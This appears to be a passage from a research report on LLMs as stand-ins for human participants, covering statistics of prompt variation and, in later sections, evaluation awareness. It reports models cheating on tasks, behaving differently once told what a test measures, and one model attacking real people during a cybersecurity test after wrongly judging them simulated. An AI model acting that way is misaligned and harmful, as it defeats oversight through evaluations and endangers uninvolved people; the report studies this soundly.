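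This is why o4-mini's small reaction to its own failed investment looked moderate in standardised terms. The difference of $0.53 million gives an effect size of 0.54 when divided by the model's standard deviation of $0.98 million, but only about 0.1 when divided by the standard deviation of about $5 million among Dhanda and colleagues' participants.

The same difference can also be statistically significant for the model but not for people. With 500 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation times √(2/500), which is about $0.06 million for the model and $0.32 million for people. A difference of $0.53 million is therefore more than eight standard errors for the model but only 1.7 for people, below the usual threshold of about two. Thousands more runs would make the model's result more certain, but only for o4-mini and those prompts.

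Researchers can learn more by varying the wording, but they still can't count every run separately. Suppose they write ten versions of a prompt and run each 50 times, and half of the variation in the answers comes from differences between the versions. For estimating the average answer across possible wordings, the 500 runs are worth only about

500 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 20

independent answers. Lin recommends analysing such results in groups and repeating the experiment with other prompts and models.

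Models that match people on average may still miss the effect that matters here. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes large projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Staw's best-known claim, that responsibility mattered most after a failure, is an interaction. Models also produced significant results where the original human studies had found none.

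### Models that suspect a test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, write that models often recognise that they are being tested and speculate about the test's purpose. In a staged catastrophe, a model that believes the victims are invented has no real harm to regret, and one that guesses what reaction the researchers want to see may produce that reaction.

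Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was testing made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Their experiment resembles the wrong-name test that Bose proposed, though its tasks were about agent safety rather than psychology.

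A small, tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a similar effect. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. With the same sentence, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. As in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, the sentence that changed the model's behaviour revealed both that the task was a test and what the test measured.

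Anthropic looked for this kind of awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the awareness seemed to influence a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how the model's behaviour changed, so nobody can correct the other results for this effect.

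A model that causes harm while believing that nobody is real may also do so when it believes the people are real. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that everything is simulated.
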